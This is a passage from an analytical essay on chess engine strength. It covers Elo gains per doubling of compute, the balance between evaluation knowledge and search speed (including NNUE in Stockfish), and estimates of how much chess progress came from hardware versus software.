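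From the top row to the bottom, the gain in balanced games falls by three quarters in Elo but by only a fifth in the pair measure, so draws account for most of the flattening in these games. The remaining fall, which is about a third with unbalanced openings, suggests that a doubling also improves play somewhat less.

### Do top engines still gain from speed?

Blass (2026), a long-standing member of the TalkChess forum, wrote in March in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that top engines now gain "almost 0" from doubling the speed, compared with about 70 Elo points in the past. He asked whether Go or a drawless version of chess would still reward speed. A member called syzygy objected that if doubling the time gained nothing, one could halve it again and again without losing any strength, which is absurd. That argument rules out a zero gain at every speed, but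 it does not refute Blass, because doubling the time can add many points at a hundredth of a second and almost none at ten minutes.

The participants argued without measurements, but existing ones answer much of the question. Blass is close to right about games played from the normal starting position with plenty of time. According to a copy of Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the draw rate between top engines under these conditions is often nearly 100%. For a development build of September 2026, NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) lists a modelled draw rate of 98.7% from an even position with most of the pieces still on the board. At that rate, an engine that won every decisive game would lead by fewer than five Elo points.

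The claim is wrong for unbalanced openings. Pohl (2025), who maintains a rating list based on such openings, gave the engine Torch 3 30% more time in games of about three minutes a side. It gained 20 Elo points over 15,000 games against other engines, which is about 53 points per doubling, give or take perhaps 15. Software progress is also still measurable, since Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses against Stockfish 18.

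H. G. Muller, another participant, pointed out that playing strength has a ceiling in every game, because an engine with enough time could solve the game. It is harder to establish how close today's engines are to this ceiling. A high draw rate is weak evidence that they are close, since two flawed players can draw if neither can exploit the other's mistakes. With eight minutes per game, Stockfish 14 lost about 6% of its balanced pairs to Stockfish 17, so it made mistakes that a better program could exploit.

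The ceiling also does not correspond to a fixed rating. Kai Laskos, a forum member who had run many of these experiments, once predicted that doubling would stop helping Komodo at a rating of 3700 to 3800 on the CCRL list. By November 2020 Stockfish 12 was already near 3700, and in *Doubling of time control* Laskos withdrew all such general claims because the ceiling depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. A perfect player might even have a lower rating than an imperfect one if it treats all drawing moves as equal, because it would not favor the lines in which a weaker opponent is most likely to go wrong.

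Christopher Whittington instead attributed the flattening to the engine having fewer chances per second to change its preferred move, because each new ply takes longer as a search gets deeper. That is true, but Komodo gained about the same depth from every doubling of speed, so its chances per doubling did not decline. Each extra ply could still have changed the move less often. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn tested this in 1997 by having the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. According to Heinz's summary, each extra ply from 9 to 14 changed the preferred move in 15% to 17% of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still changed its choice about 15% of the time at 16 plies.

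Fritz's gain per ply was falling steadily at some of these depths. If the programs are comparable, the new moves must have mattered less, perhaps because the engine was often replacing a good move with an equally good one. Guid and Bratko (2007) repeated this type of test with three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the returns from deeper search diminish, and that how quickly they diminish depends on how balanced the position is, the quality of the evaluation function and, to some extent, the phase of the game.

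### Self-play and other opponents

Most of these figures come from engines playing themselves, which can exaggerate the value of speed. *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed* (Nerici, 2003) points out that the copy searching deeper sees everything the other copy sees "and then a little bit more". The two copies also share an evaluation function, so they tend to misjudge the same positions, and almost nothing but depth can decide the game. An unrelated opponent may win because it evaluates a position better, and a little more depth will not always prevent that. The 35 points in Nerici's title come from the Swedish rating list, where engines on faster computers play a range of engines on slower ones. Nerici expected the gain against people to be smaller still.

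Other comparisons suggest a smaller effect. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Laskos kept the opponent, Houdini 3, at one second per move and varied the time for Komodo 5. Komodo gained 107 points from half a second to one, 93 from one to two, and 81 from two to four, with at least 2,000 games at each setting. In fastgm's self-play matches, Komodo 9.3 gained 112 and 101 points over roughly the same range as the last two doublings, about a fifth more, although the versions and computers were different.

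Larry Kaufman, one of Komodo's developers, used public rating lists to estimate the gain from doubling speed. He compared Komodo's 64-bit and 32-bit editions, which played identically except that the 64-bit one ran almost exactly twice as fast. Across seven successive versions, the 64-bit edition was rated an average of 71 points higher on the CCRL list for games of 40 moves in 40 minutes, and every gap was between 62 and 82. These ratings came from games against many different engines, so the 70-point rule was not just a product of self-play. The rule fairly described one family of engines at the speeds and strengths of the time.

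### Closing a 500-point gap

Suppose one engine trails another by 500 points and its programmers want to catch up with speed alone. At 70 points per doubling, they need about 7.1 doublings (500/70), or 140 times the compute. At 30 points, they need 16.7 doublings, or about 100,000 times the compute. An engine that took one second per move would take two minutes and 20 seconds in the first case and 29 hours in the second.

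The required factor is 2^(500/*E*), so a small error in *E* changes it greatly. At 35 points per doubling the programmers would need 20,000 times the compute, and at 25 they would need a million times. That 10-point difference is well within the uncertainty of most measurements at high node counts, and using a different set of openings can change the figure by more than 10 points.

Both calculations also assume that *E* stays constant. Komodo gained 490 points from the first 16-fold increase in compute but only 276 from the next. Ajedrecista, a forum member, fitted a curve to fastgm's results that levels off about 860 points above the 10-second version. The slowest version was at 766, so on this fit more speed could add only about 100 points and could never close a 500-point gap. Ajedrecista chose the ceiling somewhat arbitrarily, by averaging the values that each data point implied. Without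 that adjustment, the curve overestimated the slowest version's rating by almost 200 points.

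## What game knowledge adds and what it costs in speed

Elo per doubling lets programmers estimate in advance whether new knowledge is worth more than the search it displaces.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a new evaluation function gains *k* Elo points when the old and new versions of a program search equal numbers of nodes, but makes the program *s* times slower. In a timed game, the new version searches only 1/*s* as many nodes. It therefore loses log₂(*s*) doublings, each worth *E* points:

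net gain = *k* − *E* × log₂(*s*)

A program whose evaluation halves its speed loses one doubling of nodes searched, which is worth *E* points. If the evaluation adds 50 points at equal node counts, the program becomes 20 points weaker when *E* is 70 and 20 points stronger when *E* is 30. The table shows how many points knowledge must add at equal node counts to make up for the lost speed.

| Slowdown | Needed at *E* = 70 | Needed at *E* = 30 |
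|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 23 | 10 |
| 2 times | 70 | 30 |
| 4 times | 140 | 60 |
| 10 times | 233 | 100 |
| 500 times | 628 | 269 |

Because *E* generally falls as engines search more nodes, faster hardware reduces how much playing strength an engine loses when added knowledge slows it down. By fastgm's measurements, an evaluation that made Komodo 16 times slower would have had to add 490 points to make up for the lost speed in games of 160 seconds, but only 276 in games of 43 minutes.

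The rule assumes that the two effects add. The assumption holds exactly if testers measure *k* at the smaller node count that the slower version will reach, and measure *E* with the old version. If they measure *k* at another node count, they also assume that the knowledge is worth the same at both.

Adding knowledge to an evaluation function often isn't worth the lost speed, because search can find some of the same information. A term for pieces under attack helps a program that looks one ply ahead, but a deeper search will find many of the captures anyway. As hardware improves, the lost speed matters less, but such knowledge also becomes less useful, perhaps just as quickly. Knowledge about a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, stays useful longer because a search may never reach the end of the game. A better evaluation can also improve the search by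 helping it put good moves first and discard bad ones sooner.

### Knowledge and search in three games

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) argued in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* that a game-playing program needs both search and knowledge. Perfect knowledge, such as the rule for nim, makes search unnecessary, and exhaustive search makes knowledge unnecessary, but neither is feasible in an interesting game. They proposed a revised graph of the trade-off between the two and supported it with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers.

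In Othello and checkers, each additional ply brought a smaller benefit than the last, but chess experiments seemed to show a constant one. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that a chess program that searched one ply deeper than its opponent scored roughly 80% of the points. That is a lead of about 240 Elo points, almost the same as Thompson had measured with Belle. If the gain never shrank, knowledge that slowed the search would sacrifice just as much playing strength on faster hardware.

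Junghanns and Schaeffer called the chess results misleading and attributed them to the properties of chess and of chess programs rather than to the trade-off itself. The later and much larger Fritz experiment supports their view, since the gain from an extra ply did shrink with depth. The break-even point therefore depends on the game as well as the hardware. If one more ply adds little in checkers at a depth where it still adds a lot in chess, a checkers program loses less by using a slower evaluation at that depth.

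### NNUE: a network that suits a fast search

A conventional neural network recalculates everything for each position, which is far too slow for an engine that examines tens of millions of positions per second. NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", avoids most of this work because consecutive positions in a search differ by only one move. Yu Nasu designed it for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and programmers later adapted it for the chess engine Stockfish.

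cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes an early version. The network has two sets of yes-or-no inputs, one from each king's point of view. A typical input is "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on e4". There are 64 squares for the king and, for each of them, 640 combinations of another piece and its square. With one unused input per king square, left over from shogi, this makes 41,024 inputs per king. At most 30 of them are "yes" at any time, because a chess position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

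Each input has a column of 256 learned weights. The first layer adds up the columns of all the "yes" inputs, giving 256 numbers for each king. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the column for the knight on its old square and adds the column for its new one. A capture requires one more subtraction, for the captured piece. The program does this for both kings, so an ordinary move uses only 1,024 to 1,536 of the first layer's 10.5 million weights. A king move takes more computation because it changes every input from that king's point of view, and the program has to add up those columns again.

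The 512 resulting numbers then pass through two layers of 32 units each and a final layer that outputs the score. The program must calculate these layers in full for every evaluation, so they are small, with about 17,500 parameters in total. All the arithmetic uses small whole numbers, which modern processors can handle many at a time.

The network's inputs do not show whether a player can still castle or capture en passant, and they leave out most of the rules for draws. This does little harm because the search follows the full rules and uses the network only to score the positions where it stops. The developers trained the first networks on millions of positions that the older Stockfish had evaluated by searching to a moderate depth. These networks therefore learned to estimate the result of that search without running it.

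### What NNUE cost and gained in 2020

NNUE roughly halved Stockfish's speed, from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million by cp4space's figures. Lichess measured a slightly smaller slowdown, 1.8 times, when it set up its analysis service for typical computers of the time. Searching 2.25 million nodes with NNUE took as long as searching 4 million with the hand-written evaluation.

The network still made Stockfish much stronger. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 games in which each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. With twice the time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points over 40,000 games. Both figures are accurate to about two points and already account for the lost speed.

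The break-even rule gives a rough estimate of the network's value before the loss of speed. For Stockfish 11, doubling the speed had been worth around 150 points in five-second games. If it was worth nearly as much in ten-second games, NNUE must have been worth at least 200 points at equal node counts. In Meloni's tests at 64 million nodes per move, NNUE was worth only about 100 points, but doubling the speed was worth only about 25. Halving the speed would therefore leave a net gain of about 75 points, not far below the 93 measured in fast games.

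These estimates are approximate because they combine different versions of Stockfish. They still show how the simple form of the rule can mislead, because the strength lost to slower search fell by over 100 points, but so did the strength gained from the knowledge. Draws may explain some of both declines.

A smaller test showed almost none of the gain. In *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, Copeland describes a 600-game tournament that Chess.com held between Stockfish 11, an early NNUE version and a slower neural-network engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela won three more games than it lost, the NNUE version scored 50%, and Stockfish 11 lost three more games than it won. These differences were too small to show which engine was stronger. The developers' tests used far more games, and their networks were still improving quickly.

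NNUE may also have made the search more efficient. SPEC, which publishes computer benchmarks, runs Stockfish 15 to a fixed depth with both types of evaluation. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* says that the neural version was faster when SPEC developed the benchmark. Since NNUE takes longer per position, the engine probably reached the same depth by searching fewer positions. The comparison covers only a few test positions, but it is a reason to doubt that evaluation quality and search speed contribute independently.

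### Removing the hand-written evaluation

At first, Stockfish kept both evaluations and chose between them position by position. A change from August 2020, quoted in *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817)*, used the network only when material was fairly balanced. If one side is a queen ahead, a quick count is usually good enough, and the time saved lets the engine search further. In the first round of tests, the change gained about 18 Elo points.

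The exceptions were positions where the quick count was wrong, such as fortresses, in which one side can have much more material but cannot make progress. Stockfish's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* describes a later change that made the engine rely more on the slower network as moves went by without a capture or a pawn move, a sign that the quick count might be wrong.

By 2023 Stockfish's hand-written evaluation added so little playing strength that the developers deleted it. It made up about a quarter of the engine's code, and they considered it probably the best of its kind. *Remove classical evaluation* reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which the engine lost only 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points without it. The developers expected the loss to be even smaller in longer games, and accepted it because the code was not worth maintaining.

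They also suggested that a faster, less accurate network might take over the same job. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written evaluation, added a second, smaller network. Stockfish 19 removed the smaller network in 2026 because the engine played better without it in positions where that network had been weak. Six years earlier, the hand-written evaluation had still scored every position.

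People still design much of the rest of the engine. SPEC's description of Stockfish 15 lists alpha-beta search, move ordering, and rules for extending interesting lines and cutting short or discarding doubtful ones. Stockfish 18 also has a "correction history", which adjusts evaluations using patterns found earlier in the same search. Much of this is knowledge about how to search, and some of it would be useful in other games. The more specific chess knowledge is in the network's weights, which come from training, and in its inputs, which people choose. For example, the developers added inputs for pairs of pawns in version 19 and removed some redundant ones for threats.

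### Choosing knowledge by playing thousands of games

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a network of volunteers' computers, using a sequential test, which has no fixed number of games. The test compares two hypotheses about how much a change gains. For the fortress change, the first stage compared a loss of 0.5 Elo points with a gain of 1.5. As results arrive, the program calculates:

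log-likelihood ratio = ln(probability of these results if the gain is 1.5 / probability if it is −0.5)

The change passes if the log-likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Since ln 19 is about 2.94, a change passes when its results are about 19 times as likely under the higher hypothesis as under the lower one. These thresholds limit the chance of a wrong decision to about 5% when either hypothesis is exactly true.

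Larger improvements pass in fewer games. The change that restricted the network to balanced positions needed 3,168 games in the first stage. The fortress change needed 51,824 because it gained only about 1.2 Elo points in them. It then had to pass a second stage, which allowed more time per game, used stricter hypotheses (gains of 0.25 and 1.75 points) and took another 29,768 games. A change that weakens the program by half a point has about a 5% chance of passing the first stage and a smaller chance of passing the second, so it should pass both less than once in 400 attempts.

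Both versions get the same time rather than the same number of nodes, so the test measures the net gain directly, and the developers do not need to know *k*, *E* or *s*. People propose the knowledge and use computation to select what to keep, often for gains too small to notice by watching games.

However, the short first stage can reject useful knowledge because it slows the engine. For Stockfish 15, a doubling adds about 95 points in five-second games. An engine slowed by 5% would therefore lose nearly 7 points in those games, but less than 2 in long games, where a doubling adds 25. A new evaluation term that adds 4 points at any node count but slows the engine by 5% will probably fail the first stage, even though it would help in long games.

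The threat inputs added in November 2025, which mark which pieces attack which others, passed their tests at every speed. The forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025) quotes the test results, from which the gains below can be calculated.

| Length of games | Games played | Net Elo gain | Game pairs won per pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 63,424 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| Long | 27,876 | 3.8 | 1.10 |
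| Very long | 12,458 | 7.0 | 1.23 |

Carl Bicknell, a forum member, found this confusing. He had expected better evaluation to help most when an engine searches few nodes, and the advantage to shrink towards zero as it searches more. Another member, syzygy, answered that the new inputs slow Stockfish down, so it needs enough time to make up for the lost speed. He added that a more accurate evaluation might also make the search more efficient. The first explanation is an example of the break-even rule, since with more time the harm from lost speed falls faster than the value of the knowledge.

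The trend is suggestive, but the exact gains are uncertain. The statistical error alone is about 1.4 points for the short games and 2.7 points for the very long ones. Sequential tests that stop as soon as a change passes also tend to overstate the gain.

The result also depended on the processor. A developer quoted in *Stockfish TI is coming* said that an earlier version of the threat inputs gained about 15 Elo points on ARM chips, the type used in most phones, but nothing so far on x86 chips from Intel and AMD. A later ARM test with longer games found a gain of 14 points, while the x86 version needed further work before the inputs made the engine stronger. The network gives a position the same score on either chip, so the difference must come from how much it slows the engine.

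### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and it uses much more computation per position than Stockfish. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search guided by a deep neural network, which normally runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and has no equivalent of NNUE's fast updates. cp4space put Leela's speed at about 40,000 positions per second, compared with 50 million for Stockfish with NNUE. Copeland gave a ratio of 500 to one, but the ratio depends on the hardware.

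A ratio of 500 is about nine doublings. If both engines gained equally from searching more positions, Leela would need to be 628 points stronger at equal node counts to match the other engine at *E* = 70, or 269 points stronger at *E* = 30. Since the two engines were almost level in Chess.com's tournament, Leela evidently evaluated individual positions far better. The exact difference can't be calculated because the engines search differently and their node counts aren't directly comparable.

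The two approaches were close before Stockfish adopted NNUE. Leela won Season 17 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose two best engines meet in a 100-game final. Stockfish, still using its hand-written evaluation, won the rematch the next season by 53.5 to 46.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish won every season from then until Season 28 in 2025.

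Leela lost all six finals from Season 23 to Season 28. Its scores, which Uri Blass lists in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), ranged from 41.5 to 48 points and averaged 44, equivalent to a deficit of about 41 Elo points. In the Season 28 final, Stockfish won 36 games, Leela won 21 and 43 were drawn, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). One of Stockfish's wins came when Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug. Leela did not reach the Season 29 final in 2026, where Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

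The gap between Stockfish and Leela can look much larger on rating lists than in their finals. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites CCRL ratings from 19 April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. That 208-point difference implies an expected score of 77% for Stockfish, but it averaged 56% in its six finals against Leela. Draws are unlikely to explain the smaller gap in the finals, since 57 of the 100 games in Season 28 were decisive.

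Hardware is a more likely explanation, although the ratings also come from a different pool of opponents. TCEC gives Leela so much GPU power that one forum member compared it to "tying a rocket to a horse". The paper cites the two CCRL ratings without describing the hardware. With a slower GPU, Leela would search fewer positions in the same time and play worse, while Stockfish would be unaffected because it runs on the main processor. Giving both programs equal time therefore doesn't give them equal computation, and organisers can shift the result by changing the hardware alone.

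Stockfish's victories are also partly due to Leela's knowledge. For version 14, Stockfish's developers added billions of positions evaluated by Leela to their training data. For version 19, they used a strong Leela network to rescore all of their training positions. Stockfish's small network thus learns to approximate the evaluations of Leela's slower one, and does so quickly enough for a fast search. The finals therefore do not show how a fast search would perform without knowledge from a slower engine.

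## How much of chess progress came from hardware and how much from software

Chess computers became far faster in the same decades that their programs improved. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov in 1996?*, rates the best engines on ordinary 1996 computers at roughly 2300 and today's Stockfish near 3700. Those two ratings alone don't show whether most of the rise came from better programs or faster computers.

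### Four combinations of engine and computer

Testers can separate the two causes by running an old and a new engine on both an old and a new computer:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | *a* | *a* + *H* |
| New engine | *a* + *S* | *a* + *H* + *S* + *I* |

*H* is the number of points the new computer adds with the old engine, and *S* is the number the new engine adds on the old computer. *I* is the interaction, the number of points by which the gain from changing both differs from *H* + *S*. If *I* is zero, software's share of the progress is *S*/(*H* + *S*). Otherwise the share depends on the order of the changes, because the new engine adds *S* + *I* points if the computer changes first and *S* points if the engine changes first.

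The interaction between hardware and software could be negative, because strong engines often gain less from extra speed than weak ones. It could also be positive, because a new engine may use methods that help only in a deep search.

A direct match between engines of very different ages often shows that the gap in strength is large, but not how large. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) ran Stockfish 14 against Rebel 6.0, one of the strongest engines of the 1990s, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games. To measure such gaps, testers include engines of intermediate strength and add up the smaller differences. In the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, a member called michiguel compared this to finding the height of a building by measuring each storey.

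### Are new engines better, or just better suited to fast computers?

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano divided the progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A programmer who expects a search of millions of positions will choose different methods from one who expects thousands, so some of a new engine's advantage might disappear on an old machine.

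Christiano, an AI researcher who wanted to know how fast software improves, offered up to $10,000 for a clean experiment with two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the test is how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the test is how much compute the old engine needs to keep up. This measures improvement and adaptation to modern hardware together. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs 1% of the old engine's compute in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's compute in the second. Software progress would be a factor of 100 by the first measure and 10,000 by the second.

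### Stockfish 8 at the speed of a 1997 desktop

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) had already reported an experiment close to the first match. Hardware overhang means that computers are fast enough for a task before anyone has written a good enough program. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of nodes Stockfish 8 could search. The ratings came from about 10,000 games that Stockfish 8 played against slower copies of itself and older engines.

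Stockfish 8 rated about 3400 at modern speed and still about 3000 at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common desktop processor of 1997. Its rating fell to 2850, Hippke's figure for Kasparov, at 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than the 70 million that a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 could run. On this estimate, a desktop computer with the right program could have matched the world champion in 1994, three years before Deep Blue did.

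Instructions per second only roughly predict a chess engine's speed, so Hippke repeated the analysis in 2021 using Stockfish 8's measured speed on old processors. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the engine reaches Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, about nine years before the PC engines of the time did.

Hippke's own benchmarks suggest a slightly earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that Hippke used for the ratings. Stockfish 8 was rated 2977 when it searched 136,500 positions per move. Hippke warned that the speeds assigned to older years could be wrong by a factor of a few, so the evidence is not precise enough to distinguish 1994 from 1997.

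The simulation also kept memory constant, although old computers had far less, and did not adapt the program to old processors. Hippke thought that adapting it might make it a few times faster.

### Earlier attempts to split the gain

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, compared its 1995 version with its best version from about 2010. On the same computer, with 30,000 games per test, the newer version was 360 points stronger (*Final results*, a forum post under his username, bob).

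Hyatt estimated that computers had become about 1,000 times faster for Crafty, or ten doublings. He halved the old version's time twice, which lowered its rating by 76 points and then by another 88. At 80 points per doubling, faster hardware added 800 points, so software contributed about a third of the total gain. Hyatt did not much trust either figure but expected the ratio to hold. Eight of the ten doublings are an extrapolation, and since the loss grew as Crafty got slower, 800 points may be an underestimate.

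Another forum member objected that Crafty's progress might not be typical of chess engines in general. Two versions of Crafty had finished third and fourth in a 1996 championship, but by about 2010 Hyatt thought Crafty was 200 to 300 points behind the leading engine, Rybka. Adding those points to the software gain raises software's share to between 41% and 45%.

Hippke's 2021 comparison covers a later and shorter period, from Stockfish 3 in 2013 to Stockfish 13 in 2021. It uses a good processor for under $1,000 from each year. The newer processor ran Stockfish about 8 times as fast. Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. Better software was therefore equivalent to about five doublings of speed, compared with three from better hardware.

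Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. Stockfish 13 was rated 379 points above Stockfish 3 on the CCRL list, and 631 points above it in the Stockfish team's tests of its own versions, which tend to exaggerate gains. Since 189 is 50% of 379 and 30% of 631, Hippke concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of progress and algorithms the rest.

This calculation overstates hardware's share. Both rating gaps compare the two versions at the same speed, so all 379 or 631 points come from software. Adding the 189 points from hardware brings the totals to 568 and 820, of which hardware contributed 33% or 23%. If we count doublings instead, hardware accounts for three out of eight, or 38%. All of Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split may be different in longer games.

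Hyatt and Hippke disagree partly because hardware was improving at different rates. Ten doublings in 15 years is one every 18 months, while three doublings in eight years is one every 32 months. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes a larger share to computing power, between 49% and 94% of the improvement in a group of fields that includes chess and Go. It also finds that steady improvement takes exponentially more computing power, which is consistent with a roughly constant gain per doubling.

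### Modern engines on a 1996 computer

In November 2026 Carlini published a test on actual old hardware. The computer had 64 MB of memory and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor released in November 1995. It would have cost four or five thousand dollars new. Language models wrote most of the code, including a minimal operating system that starts from a floppy disk.

The first experiment began with Crafty 11.13, a competitive engine from 1996. Carlini ran it on the Pentium and on a modern Ryzen 7 processor, then added 30 years of improvements, including late move reductions, a better quiescence search and an NNUE evaluation. The second experiment used Stockfish. A basic port only made the program fit the old machine's memory and 32-bit arithmetic. A tuned version also adjusted its methods to suit the slow processor. Carlini reported these ratings:

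| Engine and processor | 1 s per move | 10 s per move | 30 s per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 Crafty, Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 | – |
| 1996 Crafty, Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | – | – |
| Modernised Crafty, Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 | – |
| Stockfish, basic port, Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 | – |
| Stockfish, tuned, Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 | 3180 ± 80 |

A modern engine on the Pentium also played 100 games against the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware, winning 78, drawing 17 and losing 5.

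Uri Blass had proposed a match of this kind in *Hardware vs Software*, in a debate that began after a 2008 tournament. He wanted the new engine Rybka 3, running on a computer from 2000, to play an engine from 2000 running on a new computer. Another participant, Don, thought a programmer who went back in time with modern knowledge could gain no more than a couple of years of hardware progress would bring. Carlini's result is strong evidence against that view, at least if the programmer could take the code of 2026 along.

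The score of 86.5% corresponds to a lead of about 320 Elo points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 250 to 420. Carlini's summary of the match omits the name of the modern engine and the time per move. If the engine was the tuned Stockfish at one second per move, the ratings in the table predict a lead of 232 points, give or take about 100, which is compatible with the result.

The match is useful because it compares *S* with *H* directly, without running the new engine on the new computer. For these two engines, 30 years of software improvements added far more playing strength than 30 years of hardware improvements.

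### Does software account for most of the gain?

Carlini attributes 720 of a total gain of 1,335 points, or 54%, to better programming, based on the Crafty experiment at one second per move. Modern methods raised the rating on the Pentium from 1999 to 2718, a gain of 719 points, and the Ryzen raised the old engine to 2614, a gain of 615. Apart from rounding, the stated total is the sum of these two gains. Carlini's summary gives no rating for the modernised Crafty on the Ryzen, so the total depends on the assumption that modern methods would add as many points on the Ryzen as on the Pentium.

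The difference between the two gains is also uncertain. Both start from 1999, so the difference is 2718 − 2614, or 104 points. If the errors in those two ratings are independent, the difference has an error of about 103 points, which barely excludes an even split.

The ten-second ratings give some evidence about the interaction. With ten times as much time, the old Crafty gained 384 points and the modernised one gained 256, about two thirds as many. If the same ratio holds for the faster processor, the Ryzen, it would add 410 points to the modernised Crafty instead of 615. But the basic port of Stockfish gained 444 points from the extra time, more than the old Crafty. The table shows software's share under three assumptions about how much the new engine gains from the new computer.

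| Gain of the new engine from the Ryzen | Total gain | Software's share if the engine changes first | Software's share if the computer changes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 (two thirds of the old engine's) | 1,129 | 64% | 46% |
| 615 (the same) | 1,334 | 54% | 54% |
| 820 (a third more) | 1,539 | 47% | 60% |

If hardware and software interact substantially, whether one of them produced "most of the gain" can therefore depend on which change is counted first. The error margins in the ten-second comparison are too wide to establish the size of the interaction, or even to tell with confidence whether it is positive or negative.

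The split also depends on which new engine is used. At one second per move, the basic port of Stockfish was 497 points stronger than the 1996 Crafty, and the tuned version was 847 points stronger. If the hardware and software gains add, software's share is 45% with the basic port and 58% with the tuned one.

The 350-point gap between the two versions is the best available evidence on Christiano's question. An engine designed for modern computers lost a large part of its advantage on an old one, and tuning recovered it. Tuning added only 169 points at ten seconds per move, which would make sense if the basic port needed a larger search to work well. But some of the 350 points probably came from code that ran faster on the Pentium rather than from changes in how the engine searched.

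### The estimate of 3300

Carlini's main estimate is a rating of 3300 ± 87 at championship pace, or about six minutes per move. Playing many games at that pace on one old computer would take too long, so Carlini extrapolated from shorter games. He assumed that each tripling of the time gains 70 points, both from 1 to 10 seconds and from 10 to 30.

The ratings support this only for the second step. The tuned Stockfish gained 263 points from 1 to 10 seconds and 71 points from 10 to 30 seconds. The first step is a tenfold increase, or about 2.1 triplings, so it gained about 125 points per tripling. The gain per tripling was falling quickly, although the 71-point gain is very uncertain because the two ratings have errors of about 80 points each.

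Going from 30 seconds to six minutes is a factor of 12, or about 2.3 triplings. At 70 points each, that would raise the rating from 3180 to about 3340. Carlini calculated 3350, then rounded down to 3300 to allow for diminishing returns. If the gain per tripling kept falling as it did in the measurements, the result would be about 3270. The mistake about the first step therefore makes little difference to the final estimate.

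Carlini expected the engine to score about nine points out of ten against Kasparov, whose rating was just under 2800. The engine's measured rating of 3180 predicts that 90% score, whereas a lead of 500 points would predict about 95%. The comparison also assumes that ratings from engine games are on the same scale as human ratings. Carlini rates Deep Blue at 2700 and Hippke placed it at 2900, which shows how loose that assumption is. Notarianni (2026) points out in *Con l'AI un Pentium del 1996 potrebbe battere Kasparov a scacchi* that the engine, a port of Stockfish 17, has never played Kasparov.

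### Software that took modern computers to make

The main objection to all of these splits is that programmers used modern computers to develop modern software. The modernised Crafty, for example, contains a trained network. A Pentium Pro can run a small network, but nobody in 1996 could have trained one on billions of positions that a strong engine had already evaluated. A test on old hardware counts the whole program as software, including the parts that store the results of later computation.

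Christiano proposed excluding any opening books, endgame tables and learned rules of thumb that took more compute to produce than the old engine's programmers could have obtained. Including them could greatly overstate what human research had achieved.

Mass testing raises the same problem for hand-written code. In *Hardware vs Software*, Hyatt wrote that two computer clusters had changed his work on Crafty. Many ideas that sounded good turned out to weaken the program, and he could now find that out within an hour. A test of 50,000 games at half a minute each would take one modern processor core about 17 days. By Hippke's benchmarks, one core of a 2021 desktop processor searched about 700 times as many positions per second as a 75 MHz Pentium, so the Pentium would have needed more than 30 years to search as many positions. Programmers in 1995 could have tested with much shorter games, but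 they could not have checked thousands of small changes in this way.

During the same debate, Don pointed out that large tables for storing positions became possible only once computers had enough memory, and asked whether such advances counted as hardware or software. michiguel replied "Neither!" and called them "a synergistic effect". In the notation above, this is an interaction during development, which experiments with finished engines cannot measure.

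The objection applies to some improvements more than others. Null-move pruning and late move reductions are short rules that a programmer could have written and run in 1996. Hyatt thought most people would rank them as the two biggest software advances, and Blass argued that both would have worked on old hardware at tournament pace. Stockfish 8 also reached champion level at the speed of a 1997 desktop without a neural network, although its developers had used mass testing to choose which ideas to keep.

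## Trading training computation for search at play time

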